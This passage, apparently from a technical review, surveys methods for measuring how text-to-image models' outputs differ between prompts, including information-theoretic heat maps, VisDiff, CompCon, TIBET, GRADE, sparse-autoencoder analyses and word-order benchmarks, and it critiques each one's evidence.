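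In a picture of a woman in a hospital, removing "bed" from the caption had no visible effect. The attention map highlighted the bed, but the conditional information was low, presumably because the rest of the caption already implied a bed. Across all the photographs, the amount of change correlated at 0.34 with conditional information and 0.24 with attention. For the location of the change, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.21.

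These correlations are modest. Kong and colleagues found that removing a word with little conditional information generally changed the picture little. Removing a word with a lot of it, however, could change the whole picture, because a small change in the first denoising step affects all later steps. The map shows where the word affects the denoising of the existing picture, which may not be where a picture generated without the word would differ.

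They also swapped words, such as "bear" for "elephant", and compared the resulting change in the image with the difference between the two words' conditional information. Much of the original picture often stayed the same, and the changes were mainly in the parts related to the swapped word. This is close to what someone comparing two similar prompts wants to see.

### Dividing the information between two words

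Conditional information can undercount words that overlap. In "turboprop airplane", each word may add little once the other is present, even though together they determine what the picture shows. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, try to separate the overlap. They divide the information that two words give about an image into four parts:

information from both words = redundancy + unique part of word 1 + unique part of word 2 + synergy

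Redundancy is the information the words share, and synergy is the information they provide only together. For example, "bat" with "baseball" suggests sports equipment, while "bat" alone could also mean the animal.

The calculation needs the probability of each word, which Zawar and colleagues take from BERT, a text model. A word's surprise is −log₂ of its probability, in bits. The image reduces this surprise by the pointwise information, and the redundancy is

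redundancy = lowest surprise before seeing the image − lowest surprise after seeing it

Suppose "bed" starts with a surprise of 8 bits and "mattress" with 10. An image supplies 5 bits about "bed", 6 about "mattress" and 6.5 about the pair. The remaining surprises are 3 and 4 bits, so the redundancy is 8 − 3 = 5 bits. That leaves nothing unique to "bed", 1 bit unique to "mattress" and 0.5 bits of synergy.

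As written, this formula has a serious weakness when applied to single patches. Suppose a patch supplies 0.1 bits about "bed" and none about "giraffe", and their initial surprises are 8 and 10 bits respectively. The redundancy is 8 − 7.9 = 0.1 bits, so the formula counts all the information about "bed" as shared with "giraffe", and the unique part of "giraffe" is −0.1 bits. When one word is much more common than the other, the redundancy map can be the same as the common word's map.

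Researchers don't agree on how to define redundancy. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) describes it as hard to define and compute. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses another definition, under which none of the four parts can be negative. The same two words could therefore have different redundancies under the two definitions.

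**Synonyms and related words.** Zawar and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 132 prompts that each contained a pair of synonyms. In the examples they show, the redundancy map highlighted the bed for "bed" and "mattress", and the solid shape for "cube" and "cuboid". The overlap between the two words' information or attention maps looked much sparser than these redundancy maps. But before taking the overlap, the researchers kept only values more than 1.5 standard deviations above each map's average, which would make almost any map sparse.

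They also used 197 pairs of related objects from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and 798 pairs from WordNet. For "cat" and "elephant", the model drew one animal with features of both, and for "pizza" and "sandwich" it drew only one of the foods. Redundancy was high on the merged animal and on the single food. Zawar and colleagues conclude that the model treats the two words as the same concept. But they calculated the redundancy from pictures that already showed this failure, so it may describe the failure without explaining it. Pictures that show both objects correctly would be a useful control.

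Another 242 prompts used 121 ambiguous words in two contexts each. "Bowl" had high synergy with "ceramic" in one prompt and with "game" in another, and the model drew the right meaning both times. When a prompt used "mole" for a spy among coworkers, the synergy with "coworker" was low and the model drew the animal. These cases fit the theory, but Zawar and colleagues don't report a success rate across the 242 prompts.

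**Biased associations.** For 188 occupations, they generated one image of a man and one of a woman, from prompts such as "Female Doctor". They then measured the redundancy between the gender and the occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Occupation | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.871 | 0.090 |
| Plumber | 0.605 | 0.038 |
| Surgeon | 0.539 | 0.055 |
| Judge | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Babysitter | 0.240 | 0.531 |
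| Teacher | 0.098 | 0.419 |
| Average of all 188 | 0.286 | 0.194 |

The pattern matches familiar stereotypes. A similar test with four ethnic labels gave average redundancies of 0.255 for "Caucasian", 0.236 for "Hispanic", 0.233 for "Asian" and 0.133 for "Black". Zawar and colleagues infer that the model is less likely to draw Black people, whatever the occupation.

The test does not establish that conclusion, because every prompt named the ethnicity. To find out how often "a doctor" produces a Black person, one would generate many images from that prompt and count. The averages may also partly reflect BERT's baseline probability for each label. Every image used the same seed, so a single odd picture could change an occupation's score.

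In a final set of examples, Zawar and colleagues removed words that their maps marked as redundant. Removing "mouse" from one prompt hardly changed the picture, while removing "laptop" changed it drastically. As with the synonyms, they report only individual cases, not an overall correlation, so there is less evidence for the redundancy maps than for conditional information.

### Newer models

The calculation also works for flow-matching models. The map then adds up the squared differences between the velocities predicted with and without the prompt, weighted as in the flow-matching formula for KL divergence.

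Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, applied the same theory to flow-matching models to find the noise levels at which different features matter. They gave the models a class label, then an outline of the object, then its detailed edges, and measured how much each addition improved the denoising. In a model that works directly on pixels, the outline mattered more than the class, and earlier in generation. Of the four image encodings they tested, only RAE gave the order class, then outline, then edges.

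A map from a single noise level can therefore miss the feature of interest, and the best level for one model may not suit another. These results come from models that take labels and outlines, so they don't show when the words of a prompt take effect. The order of the features also matters, because anything the first feature shares with later ones is attributed to the first.

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) added noise to a picture, denoised it in one step under a prompt and mapped how far the result was from the original. They did this mainly with Stable Diffusion 2 and found the same general trends in a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 3. For a picture of an orange carrot and a purple aubergine, they used prompts that described the carrot as orange, purple or green. The error was concentrated on the aubergine with all three prompts.

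An error map for one prompt may thus reflect the picture more than the wording. Subtracting the map for another prompt, as in the formula for comparing y₁ and y₂, removes the errors that both prompts share.

Fathi and colleagues accept that a large error on an object doesn't prove that the model has attached the adjective to it. To check, they ran the whole denoising process on a picture of a table and a round clock. With the prompt "a square table and another object", square shapes appeared on the clock while the table changed little. When the prompt left out "square", the clock didn't change.

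They also found that large objects dominate the total error. When they used the error to choose between two captions, the model was right 95 per cent of the time if the captions differed in the largest object, but only 59 per cent if they differed in a smaller one. Any measure that adds up squared differences over an image could have the same problem, because a clear difference in a cat's collar may contribute less to the total than a faint difference across the whole background.

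### Using the maps

A map describes one image, and another seed may give a different result. A better summary comes from marking the coat, the face and the background in many images, then averaging each region's share of the map's total. Averaging the maps themselves doesn't work, because the leopard is in a different place each time. The images should come from both prompts, since the starting image mattered in the chips and fries example.

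An imperfect denoiser can also distort the estimate. The formula subtracts one denoising error from another, and a real denoiser may be further from perfect with the prompt than without it, or the reverse, so Kong and colleagues can't tell whether their estimate is too high or too low. Pan and colleagues found that imperfect denoising of nearly clean images can raise the total, so they fitted a curve to the results at more reliable noise levels and used it to estimate the rest.

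One partial check is to compute both versions of pointwise information and compare their averages over a set of images. For a perfect denoiser, the two averages are the same over images drawn from the distribution it models. If they differ by more than sampling error, the denoiser doesn't match the images well enough for the formula to hold. Guidance can cause such a mismatch, so the images for this check should be generated without guidance.

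Deleting a word can also leave a prompt unlike anything in the training captions. Zawar and colleagues, for example, deleted "desk" from a sentence and were left with "The was a sturdy table perfect for working". Some of the change in the picture may come from the broken grammar. Replacing "desk" with a vaguer word, such as "object", would keep the sentence grammatical.

People can see patterns in heat maps that aren't real. If the program stretches each map's colours to fill the range, even a trivial difference will have a bright spot somewhere, and a reader who expects stripes may see it on the coat. All maps should use the same colour scale, and some should compare prompts that ought to mean the same thing, such as "a snow leopard" and "a picture of a snow leopard". If readers who don't know which prompts each map compares pick out the coat only for the leopard and the tiger, the pattern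 is probably real.

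## Describing what differs between two sets of images

A heat map can show that two prompts differ on an animal's coat, but someone still has to look at it and identify the difference as stripes. This is easy for a leopard and a tiger but harder for "a cosy kitchen" and "a snug kitchen", where any difference might lie in the lighting, the furniture or the time of day. Several programs search for and describe differences that nobody specified in advance. Most rely on a language model or a vision model, which can overlook a real difference or describe one that isn't there.

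### Proposing descriptions and ranking them

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, adapted a method for comparing collections of text. Their program, VisDiff, takes two sets of images and returns descriptions that fit the first set better than the second. It works as follows:

1. Draw 20 images at random from each set, and have a captioning model, BLIP-2, describe each one.
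2. Give the 40 captions to GPT-4 and ask for ten things that are more likely to be true of the first set.
3. Do this three times with new samples, which gives about 30 candidate descriptions.
4. Use CLIP to score how well each candidate fits every image in both full sets.
5. Drop the candidates whose scores don't differ significantly between the sets, and rank the rest by how well they separate the two.

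AUROC measures the separation. It is the probability that a random image from the first set fits the description better than a random image from the second. Suppose three images from the first set score 0.31, 0.28 and 0.25 for "warm light", and three from the second score 0.27, 0.24 and 0.22. The first set's image has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A useless description would get about 0.5. Since VisDiff only describes what the first set has more of, comparing two prompts requires a second run with the sets swapped.

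To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues needed pairs of image sets with a known difference. GPT-4 wrote 150 pairs of phrases at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers collected 100 images from a web search for each phrase. They added 37 pairs of sets from existing collections, mostly differing in style or setting, with 500 images in each set. GPT-4 then gave each of VisDiff's descriptions full marks, half marks or none. On a sample of 200 descriptions, its marks correlated at 0.80 with the average of four people's marks.

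| Type of difference | Example | Score of first description (%) | Best score in first five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Dogs or cats playing in a park | 88 | 99 |
| Medium | SUVs or sedans on a road | 75 | 86 |
| Hard | People doing yoga or meditating in the mountains | 61 | 80 |
| Style and setting | Sketches or ordinary photographs | 78 | 96 |

The hard pairs are the closest to a comparison of similar prompts. Ranking helped with these pairs, since the first description scored 54 per cent without it. People also missed some differences. When annotators described the sets themselves, one of their descriptions matched the official answer 76 per cent of the time.

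VisDiff tolerates some mixing, which matters because real prompts often evoke overlapping sets of images. Swapping 30 per cent of the images between the two sets of each hard pair lowered the score of the first description only from 63 to 49 per cent.

### What the captions and the ranking miss

VisDiff draws its candidate differences from captions, so it misses any difference the captions leave out. It missed the difference between cupcakes with buttercream and cupcakes with fondant because BLIP-2's captions were too general. Asking the captioning model about icing would help, but the user would have to suspect the icing already. Giving all 40 images in one grid to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, worked slightly better than captions on the easy pairs and slightly worse on the hard ones, probably because the grid lost visual detail.

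CLIP causes other errors. It is poor at judging position, so it tends to rank descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch" too low. It also ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above the more general "birds in flight" for a set of flying birds. The benchmark contains no differences in position, size or image quality, so its scores are little evidence of how well VisDiff would find them.

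A correct description can also get a poor AUROC. In the earlier example, one prompt gives red roses and white tulips, and the other gives red tulips and white roses. "Red roses" is a correct description because only the first prompt produces them. But if CLIP gives partial credit for any red flower or any rose, the first set contains both the best and the worst matches, the second set falls in between, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Asking a vision model "Is this a red rose?" would avoid the problem, since the answer would be yes for half the first set and none of the second. Dunlap and colleagues tried yes-or-no questions of this kind, but these questions did worse overall, scoring 38 per cent on the hard pairs.

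The opposite risk is reporting a difference that doesn't exist. VisDiff's significance test uses a threshold of 5 per cent for each candidate, so with 30 candidates a few irrelevant ones may pass by chance. The test also includes the images that suggested the candidate, which makes chance patterns look stronger. When the researchers mixed the two sets completely, the score fell to nearly zero, but this doesn't measure false alarms, because a program that always returned a wrong description would also score zero.

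When comparing two prompts, it is safer to propose descriptions from half of the images and test them on the other half, with a stricter threshold. Running the program on two batches of images from the same prompt shows how often it reports a false difference.

Dunlap and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.4 and 2.1. They proposed descriptions of the differences using images from one collection of prompts, then tested them on images from another. "Vibrant colors" fitted the newer version's images better, with an AUROC of 0.72 on the first collection and 0.70 on the second. "Artworks placed on stands or in frames" scored 0.64 and 0.66. They then used an edge detector to look for long, straight white lines, and found them in 13.6 per cent of the newer version's images and 5.4 per cent of the older version's. This is stronger evidence than the AUROC because it doesn't depend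 on CLIP.

### Finding the prompts that make two models differ

Some differences appear only with certain prompts. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, built the program CompCon to find them. It gives two models the same prompts and looks for a visual attribute that one model adds and the other doesn't. It then looks for what the prompts that trigger it have in common.

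In the first stage, GPT-4o receives a grid of both models' images for a prompt and lists the differences. CLIP then checks each listed attribute across all the prompts. An attribute counts as present for a prompt if it fits the first model's images well enough and fits them better than the second model's by a set margin.

The second stage searches for a description of the prompts that bring out the attribute. GPT-4o reads 25 prompts that do and 25 that don't, and describes what sets the first group apart. It then writes 25 new prompts to fit that description, without mentioning the attribute. Both models generate images for the new prompts, and CLIP checks how many show the difference. The results go into the next round, and the program keeps the description with the highest success rate.

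PixArt, one of the models tested, tended to add flames, such as a burning podium or a fiery background, to images for prompts about anger and other strong emotions, while SDXL-Lightning did not. PixArt also drew wet streets for prompts about sadness or emptiness in a city. In the search for wet streets, the share of new prompts that showed the difference rose from 8 per cent in the first round to 52 per cent in the last.

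CompCon compares models rather than prompts, so if both models drew flames for anger, it would find no difference, however strongly each model linked anger to flames. To learn what anger evokes in PixArt's images alone, one would compare its images for "an angry opera singer" and "a calm opera singer", for example with VisDiff.

The test of CompCon, however, does compare prompts. Since nobody knows all the real differences between two models, Dunlap and colleagues planted 60 differences using a single model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. One prompt might describe a quiet lake at dawn, and its partner the same lake with neon colours. Each planted difference had 50 pairs of prompts, with three pairs of images for each pair of prompts. The researchers added 200 unrelated prompts whose paired images differed only in the seed. GPT-4o marked the answers, again with half marks for a partial match.

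| Method | Score of first attribute (%) | Best score in first five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CompCon | 60 | 68 |
| VisDiff | 47 | 62 |
| Counting words in captions | 23 | 37 |
| A language model reading captions | 8 | 24 |

CompCon's description of the relevant prompts scored 64 per cent, or 78 per cent for the best of five. People spotted the planted attributes more easily. Four doctoral students made 40 assessments of a sample of the sets and named the attribute without help in 36. Because the program misses planted differences so often, its failure to find a difference doesn't establish that two prompts evoke the same images.

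The researchers also tested whether the method would report differences that didn't exist, by inserting random attributes into the program. These never appeared to separate more than 1 per cent of the prompts, compared with 15 per cent for real attributes. But this test is easy to pass, because a language model's mistakes are usually more plausible than random attributes. CLIP sometimes reported a difference in "formal attire" when both images showed it, or in "glowing red eyes" when neither did.

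The description of the prompts can be wrong even when the attribute is right. For one attribute, a menacing appearance, CompCon described the prompts as giving emotions to objects. Most of the prompts it had written also alliterated, as in "horrified hamburger" and "nervous notebook", but the description left this out. New prompts with the emotion but without the alliteration would show which of the two matters.

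### Altering the prompt on purpose

In *TIBET*, Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) start from a single prompt and test which more specific prompts produce similar images. Given the prompt "a philosopher", a language model lists ways the images might be biased, such as by gender or culture. For each, it writes altered prompts, called counterfactuals, such as one for a female philosopher. The text-to-image model then generates 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each altered one.

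A vision model, MiniGPT-v2, then answers the same questions about every image, such as "What is the gender of the person?" The program merges synonyms and counts how often each answer occurs in each set. The Concept Association Score (CAS) compares the counts for the original prompt, w, with those for an altered prompt, w′:

CAS = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

The sums run over all the answers. Suppose the 48 images of "a philosopher" show 40 men and 8 women, and those of "a female philosopher" show 2 men and 46 women. The score is (2 + 8)/(40 + 46), or 0.12. If the images of "a male philosopher" show 47 men and 1 woman, the score is (40 + 1)/(47 + 8), or 0.75. The images of "a philosopher" are therefore much more like those of "a male philosopher" than those of "a female philosopher".

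Chinchure and colleagues measure bias by taking the average distance of these scores from their mean and dividing it by its largest possible value. With only two altered prompts, this equals the gap between the two scores, which is 0.63 in the example. A low value can mean that the original images resemble both versions equally or that they resemble neither. If "a philosopher" mostly produced marble busts, both scores might be close to zero, and the measured bias would then be close to zero too.

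The score also needs a within-prompt baseline. A second batch of 48 philosophers might contain 36 men and 12 women by chance. Its CAS with the first batch would be 44/52, or 0.85, even though both batches came from the same prompt.

The answers can show what differs as well as how much. In Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of "a philosopher", the cultural answers were mostly "Greek". An altered prompt produced Native American philosophers instead, and only "man" and "serious" stayed among the five most common answers. Changing one attribute can also change another. The images of pharmacists in Asia had a higher proportion of men than those for the neutral prompt, and the images of pharmacists in Europe had a lower one. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) develops this into a tool for mapping how biases interact.

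This method can only find differences that the questions cover. For 100 prompts, people agreed with 90 per cent of the biases the language model suggested, but the model suggested only 54 per cent of those that people considered relevant. It did better on social biases such as gender and age, suggesting 87 per cent of them.

Chinchure and colleagues estimate that the vision model also gives wrong answers 18 per cent of the time. When they simulated random errors at that rate, the CAS changed by only 4.7 per cent and the bias measure by 13.1 per cent. Systematic errors would distort the measures more. For example, if MiniGPT-v2 took everyone with short hair for a man, adding more images would not correct the count.

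They therefore compared the results with human judgement. Ten people rated how strongly each of several social biases was present in ten images per prompt. The bias measure's ranking of the biases correlated with theirs at 0.51. When the researchers replaced the counted answers with CLIP similarities between the images, the correlation fell to 0.07, which is a good reason to ask specific questions when one knows what to ask.

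### Details the prompt leaves open

A prompt for a cookie rarely specifies its shape, so the model must choose one. If it draws round ones for "a cookie" and both round and square ones for "a biscuit", the two sets of images differ in a detail that neither prompt mentions. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measures how a model fills in such details.

They have GPT-4o write six prompts for each concept, three ordinary and three odd, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". It also writes questions about details the prompts leave open, each with a list of possible answers. The text-to-image model generates 100 images per prompt, and GPT-4o assigns each image one of the answers. The GRADE score is the entropy of the answers, divided by its highest possible value:

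score = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ m

Here p is the share of images with a given answer and m is the number of possible answers. The score is 1 if half of a model's umbrellas are open and half closed, and 0.14 if 98 per cent are open.

Rassin and colleagues tested 12 models on 405 details of 100 everyday concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two other models to 0.47 for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Depending on the model, 39 to 56 per cent of the details had the same answer in at least 80 per cent of the images. The larger models tended to produce less varied images, although they also differed in design and training data.

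A low score isn't always a fault, since most bananas are yellow. Real images are a fairer standard than an even split. The researchers took images from LAION, the collection of captioned web images used to train the Stable Diffusion models they examined, and chose ones whose captions didn't specify the detail. These real images scored 0.64, and the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the same captions scored 0.62. The model seems to have learned its default cookie shape largely from images whose captions don't mention shape.

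The GRADE score isn't enough to compare two prompts, because it doesn't depend on which answer is most common. If 90 per cent of one prompt's images show open umbrellas and 90 per cent of another's show closed ones, both prompts score 0.47. The total variation distance between them, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is 0.8. Rassin and colleagues used this distance to compare generated images with LAION's, and it would work equally well for two prompts.

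GPT-4o's answers agreed with the majority of three human raters for 90 per cent of 1,000 images. Its lists of possible answers were also nearly complete. No listed answer applied in 115 cases, but only three of these were due to a missing option. In most of the others, the image didn't show the requested object.

For the shape of a cake, however, agreement ranged from 88 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4's images to 99.5 per cent on SDXL-Turbo's. If GPT-4o makes more mistakes on one set than on the other, the mistakes can look like a difference between the sets, so human raters should check a sample from each prompt separately. Even with these checks, GRADE won't find a difference in plates if nobody asks whether the cookie is on a plate.

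### Finding features before naming them

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on image embeddings from the vision model DINOv2, so they did not have to write questions in advance. The autoencoder splits each embedding into 32,000 features, only a few of which are active for any one image. The method uses finished images, so it needs no access to the text-to-image model's activations.

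They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION and had four models generate an image for each caption. For each feature k, they compared its average activation in the generated images with its average activation in the real ones:

δ(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(generated average − real average))

δ is 0.5 when the average activations are equal. A concept counts as suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and as exaggerated if δ is above 0.9. Either label requires the averages to differ by about 2.2.

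The models were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. The exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and the shadows under animals, which the models drew too dark and solid. All four models had trouble with white space on documents, but only Kandinsky left out pans. The δ values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.82 with those for version 2.1, but only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

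A model may still be able to draw something labeled "suppressed". It may have left out a bird feeder that appears in a photograph because the caption doesn't mention one. Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of the largest mismatches to vague or incorrect captions. Prompting the model directly for "a bird feeder" and having people look at the results would show whether it can draw one.

The same calculation would work for two prompts, with the second prompt's images in place of the real ones. It could reveal a difference that no caption mentions, such as the darkness of a shadow. But someone has to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most, and the name may be wrong. A feature named "shadow under animal" may respond to any dark patch near the ground. One can check by seeing which new images activate it, using animals with and without shadows as well as dark rugs and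 puddles.

With 32,000 features, some will differ between any two batches by chance, so a real difference should reappear in images generated with new seeds. The method also can't find differences that DINOv2 or the autoencoder fails to represent. To test whether it can detect a particular kind of difference, one can add a known example to one set, such as a faint change in fabric texture.

### One typical image for each sense

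A picture of a typical result can show a difference that is hard to put into words. Averaging the pixels of many images produces only a blur, so *Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, 2026) averages inside the denoiser instead, which keeps the result sharp.

The researchers start 1,000 runs of one prompt from different noise. At each step, they record the activations of a layer near the middle of the denoiser and average them over the runs. They then adjust each noisy image, in 300 small changes, until its activations are close to the average, and let the denoiser take its next step. The runs converge first on the overall layout and later on smaller features. After about half of the 20 steps, the researchers stop adjusting and let the runs finish normally. By then the runs are so similar that any one of them can serve as the typical image. The process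 takes about ten hours on a consumer graphics card.

Averaging makes little sense for a word like "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, because the average of the two senses may fall where there are no real images. "Bike" has a similar problem with bicycles and motorbikes, and "dog" covers breeds that look very different. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues therefore group the images by their CLIP embeddings and average each group separately. They can also group the images by a vision model's answers to a question, for instance to get one typical doctor per ethnic group.

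Images that CLIP groups together may be far apart in the denoiser's activations, and then the group's average doesn't look like the images in it. The researchers correct this with a little extra training for each group, which steers the denoiser towards that kind of image. The typical bird for "crane" therefore comes partly from this training and partly from what the original model had learned.

A typical image also doesn't show how common each sense is. Two prompts might have the same two typical images even if one prompt mostly produces birds and the other mostly machines. The group sizes would show this difference if the grouping is right. However, CLIP may merge two senses that look alike, and a clustering method told to find five groups will divide the images into five even if the word has only two senses.

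Repeating the process with new noise shows whether the typical image is stable. The researchers did this for 12 concepts, with ten separate sets of 1,000 runs. But a typical image that blends two senses of a word could also be stable. A better test of the grouping is to generate 70 images of "a crane, the bird" and 30 of "a construction crane", remove the labels, and check whether the program recovers two groups of about those sizes.

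## Prompts that differ only slightly

Prompts that differ by one word, or only in word order, are a much harder test of both the model and the comparison than telling pictures of leopards from pictures of tigers. "A cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat" use the same words but describe different scenes. "A mouse being chased by a cat" looks less like the first prompt but describes the same scene.

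A model can pass half of this test without understanding who is chasing whom. If it always draws the cat as the hunter, its pictures will be similar for paraphrases, but also for prompts that describe opposite chases. A model whose pictures change with any change in wording will draw the opposite chases differently, but it will also draw paraphrases differently. Researchers therefore need to test both paraphrases and prompts with opposite meanings, and check that changing the meaning affects the pictures more than rewording does.

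Studies of harmless rewording give mixed results. *ContextBias* (2026) reworded prompts about people in various roles, and also swapped locations and activities, then checked which features became more or less common in the images. For both SDXL and Qwen-Image, about 93 per cent of the links between a role and a feature showed no significant change. Camera features, such as framing, were less stable, at 61 and 72 per cent. (A change that isn't significant may still be real, so these figures are somewhat generous.)

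*MetaLogic* (2025) reports worse results. It compares images from logically equivalent prompts, such as "a cat, and a dog or a bird" and "a cat and a dog, or a cat and a bird". With Flux.dev and DALL-E 3, the images mismatched in 86 per cent of comparisons of this kind, and in 54 per cent of those that only swapped two parts of the prompt. Common errors included missing objects, duplicates and changes of position. But these rates mean little without a within-prompt baseline.

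Swapping two nouns in a prompt can change the distribution of images it evokes, even when most people would say that the meaning is the same. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tests whether models put the first thing mentioned on the left, with prompts such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". If a model always does this, swapping the animals' names mirrors the whole set of images, so the distance between the two sets would be large.

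### Word order

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, built SemVarBench, a benchmark in which each item has an anchor sentence, a reordering of its words that changes the meaning and another that preserves the meaning.

The researchers took sentence patterns from Winoground, an earlier test of matching captions to pictures. In one pattern, a dog uses a wheelchair next to a person, or a person uses one next to a dog. GPT-3.5 filled the patterns with new words, and fixed rules then swapped some words to change the meaning. For the version that keeps the meaning, the researchers also allowed passive sentences and slight rephrasing. Fifteen annotators and three experts checked the sentences. This left 11,454 items, with 648 for testing (the paper also gives the test count as 684).

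Call the anchor A, the sentence with a changed meaning C and the one with the same meaning K. The model generates one image for each: I_A, I_C and I_K. A language model that can view images then gives a score S(T, I), from 0 to 1, for how well image I fits sentence T. Half of the score is for the right objects and half for the right relations between them. The effect score is

changed = |S(A, I_C) − S(A, I_A)| + |S(C, I_C) − S(C, I_A)|

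kept = |S(A, I_K) − S(A, I_A)| + |S(K, I_K) − S(K, I_A)|

effect = changed − kept

Suppose the three sentences are "the cat chasing the mouse", "the mouse chasing the cat" and "the mouse being chased by the cat". A picture that fits the sentence scores 1, and a picture with the right animals in the wrong roles scores 0.5. If the model draws all three sentences correctly, "changed" is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and "kept" is 0, so the effect is 1. If the model draws the cat chasing the mouse every time, both parts and the effect are 0. The average fit between each image and its own sentence is still (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.83, which looks like a good result.

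The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, as scored by GPT-4o. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Model | Average fit | Changed | Kept | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| SDXL | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
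| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

No model scored above 0.20 with any of the four scorers that Zhu and colleagues tried, but the size of the effect depends on the scorer. CogView-3-Plus scored 0.10 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.20 with GPT-4o. The scorers' marks for that model's images correlated with human marks at 0.54 at most.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the high values for "kept" and the low effects that the models respond to word order instead of meaning. But the benchmark uses a single image per sentence, and chance could produce the same numbers. If a model assigned the roles of hunter and prey at random, "changed" and "kept" would both average 0.5. A second image of the anchor sentence would show how much of the 0.33 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes from variation between images of the same prompt.

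The effect score doesn't require the pictures to be correct. A model that always reversed the roles would also score 1, and Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that consistently draws oranges blue and bananas green. This is a drawback when judging quality, but it helps when studying concepts, because such a model still distinguishes the sentences.

Many models scored above 0.4 on items that swap colours, while scores in most other categories stayed below 0.1. Ideogram 2 scored 0.19 on attribute values such as colour, 0.13 on comparisons such as "taller than", and only 0.07 on relations. The models could draw common relations, but when a sentence reversed one, they still tended to draw the common version.

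More training helped in some categories. Training SDXL's denoiser further on good examples raised the model's effect score for colour from 0.08 to 0.18, but the score for direction, which had far fewer examples, fell from 0.05 to 0.01. Another training method, which teaches the model to prefer one image over another, often made it more sensitive to harmless reorderings as well.

The researchers also tested whether one-sided training data was the cause. They trained SDXL on 80 images of cats chasing dogs and 80 of dogs chasing cats, then prompted it for chases between a mouse and a cat and between a bull and a man. It got 3 to 5 of 30 images right in each direction. Its errors included swapping the roles, leaving out animals, and drawing them side by side without a chase. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that ReVersion, a method for teaching a model a relation from examples,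 also failed to represent actions such as chasing, even for common combinations.

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about newer models in *NegT2IBench*, where they tested 11 models, most from 2025 or 2026. When a prompt made a single statement about colour, such as "a red cup", 85.0 per cent of the images were right. The figure was 45.8 per cent for "near" and "far from", and 41.7 per cent for "in front of" and "behind". Relations still seem harder than colours, although part of the gap arises because a relation needs two objects in the picture and a colour needs only one.

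Models can also fail to distinguish prompts that differ only in a number. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) asked for between 12 and 30 objects, using the same starting noise for each number. With a medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the larger request produced more objects in only 50.2 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, about what chance would give. For Qwen-Image, the share ranged from 36 to 100 per cent, depending on the numbers compared. A model can thus draw "three" and "four" correctly but draw "many" for both "fifteen" and "twenty-five".

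### Near-synonyms

Near-synonyms often lack the clear right answer that a swap of roles has, because their meanings overlap and a single picture may suit both. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 pairs of related Chinese abstract words, such as the words for "belief" and "faith". Six current models generated three images for each word. The prompt contained only the word and an instruction to express it in an image without any text.

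The researchers used two main tests to measure how well the images of the two words separate. The first, leave-one-out classification of the image embeddings, checks whether an image lies closer to the other images of its own word than to images of the other word. In the second, a vision-language model was given one image and both words and chose the word that fitted better, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also scored how adequately each image expressed its word, and the last column of the table gives the share of images that passed.

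| Model | Separation of embeddings | Forced choice | Adequate images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextStep-1.1 | 0.883 | 0.728 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.861 | 0.821 | 90.4 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 0.717 | 0.761 | 53.6 |
| GLM-Image | 0.650 | 0.839 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 0.611 | 0.833 | 79.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.517 | 0.906 | 12.7 |

The two measures rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Qwen-Image comes last on embeddings and first on the forced choice, and the opposite is true of NextStep-1.1.

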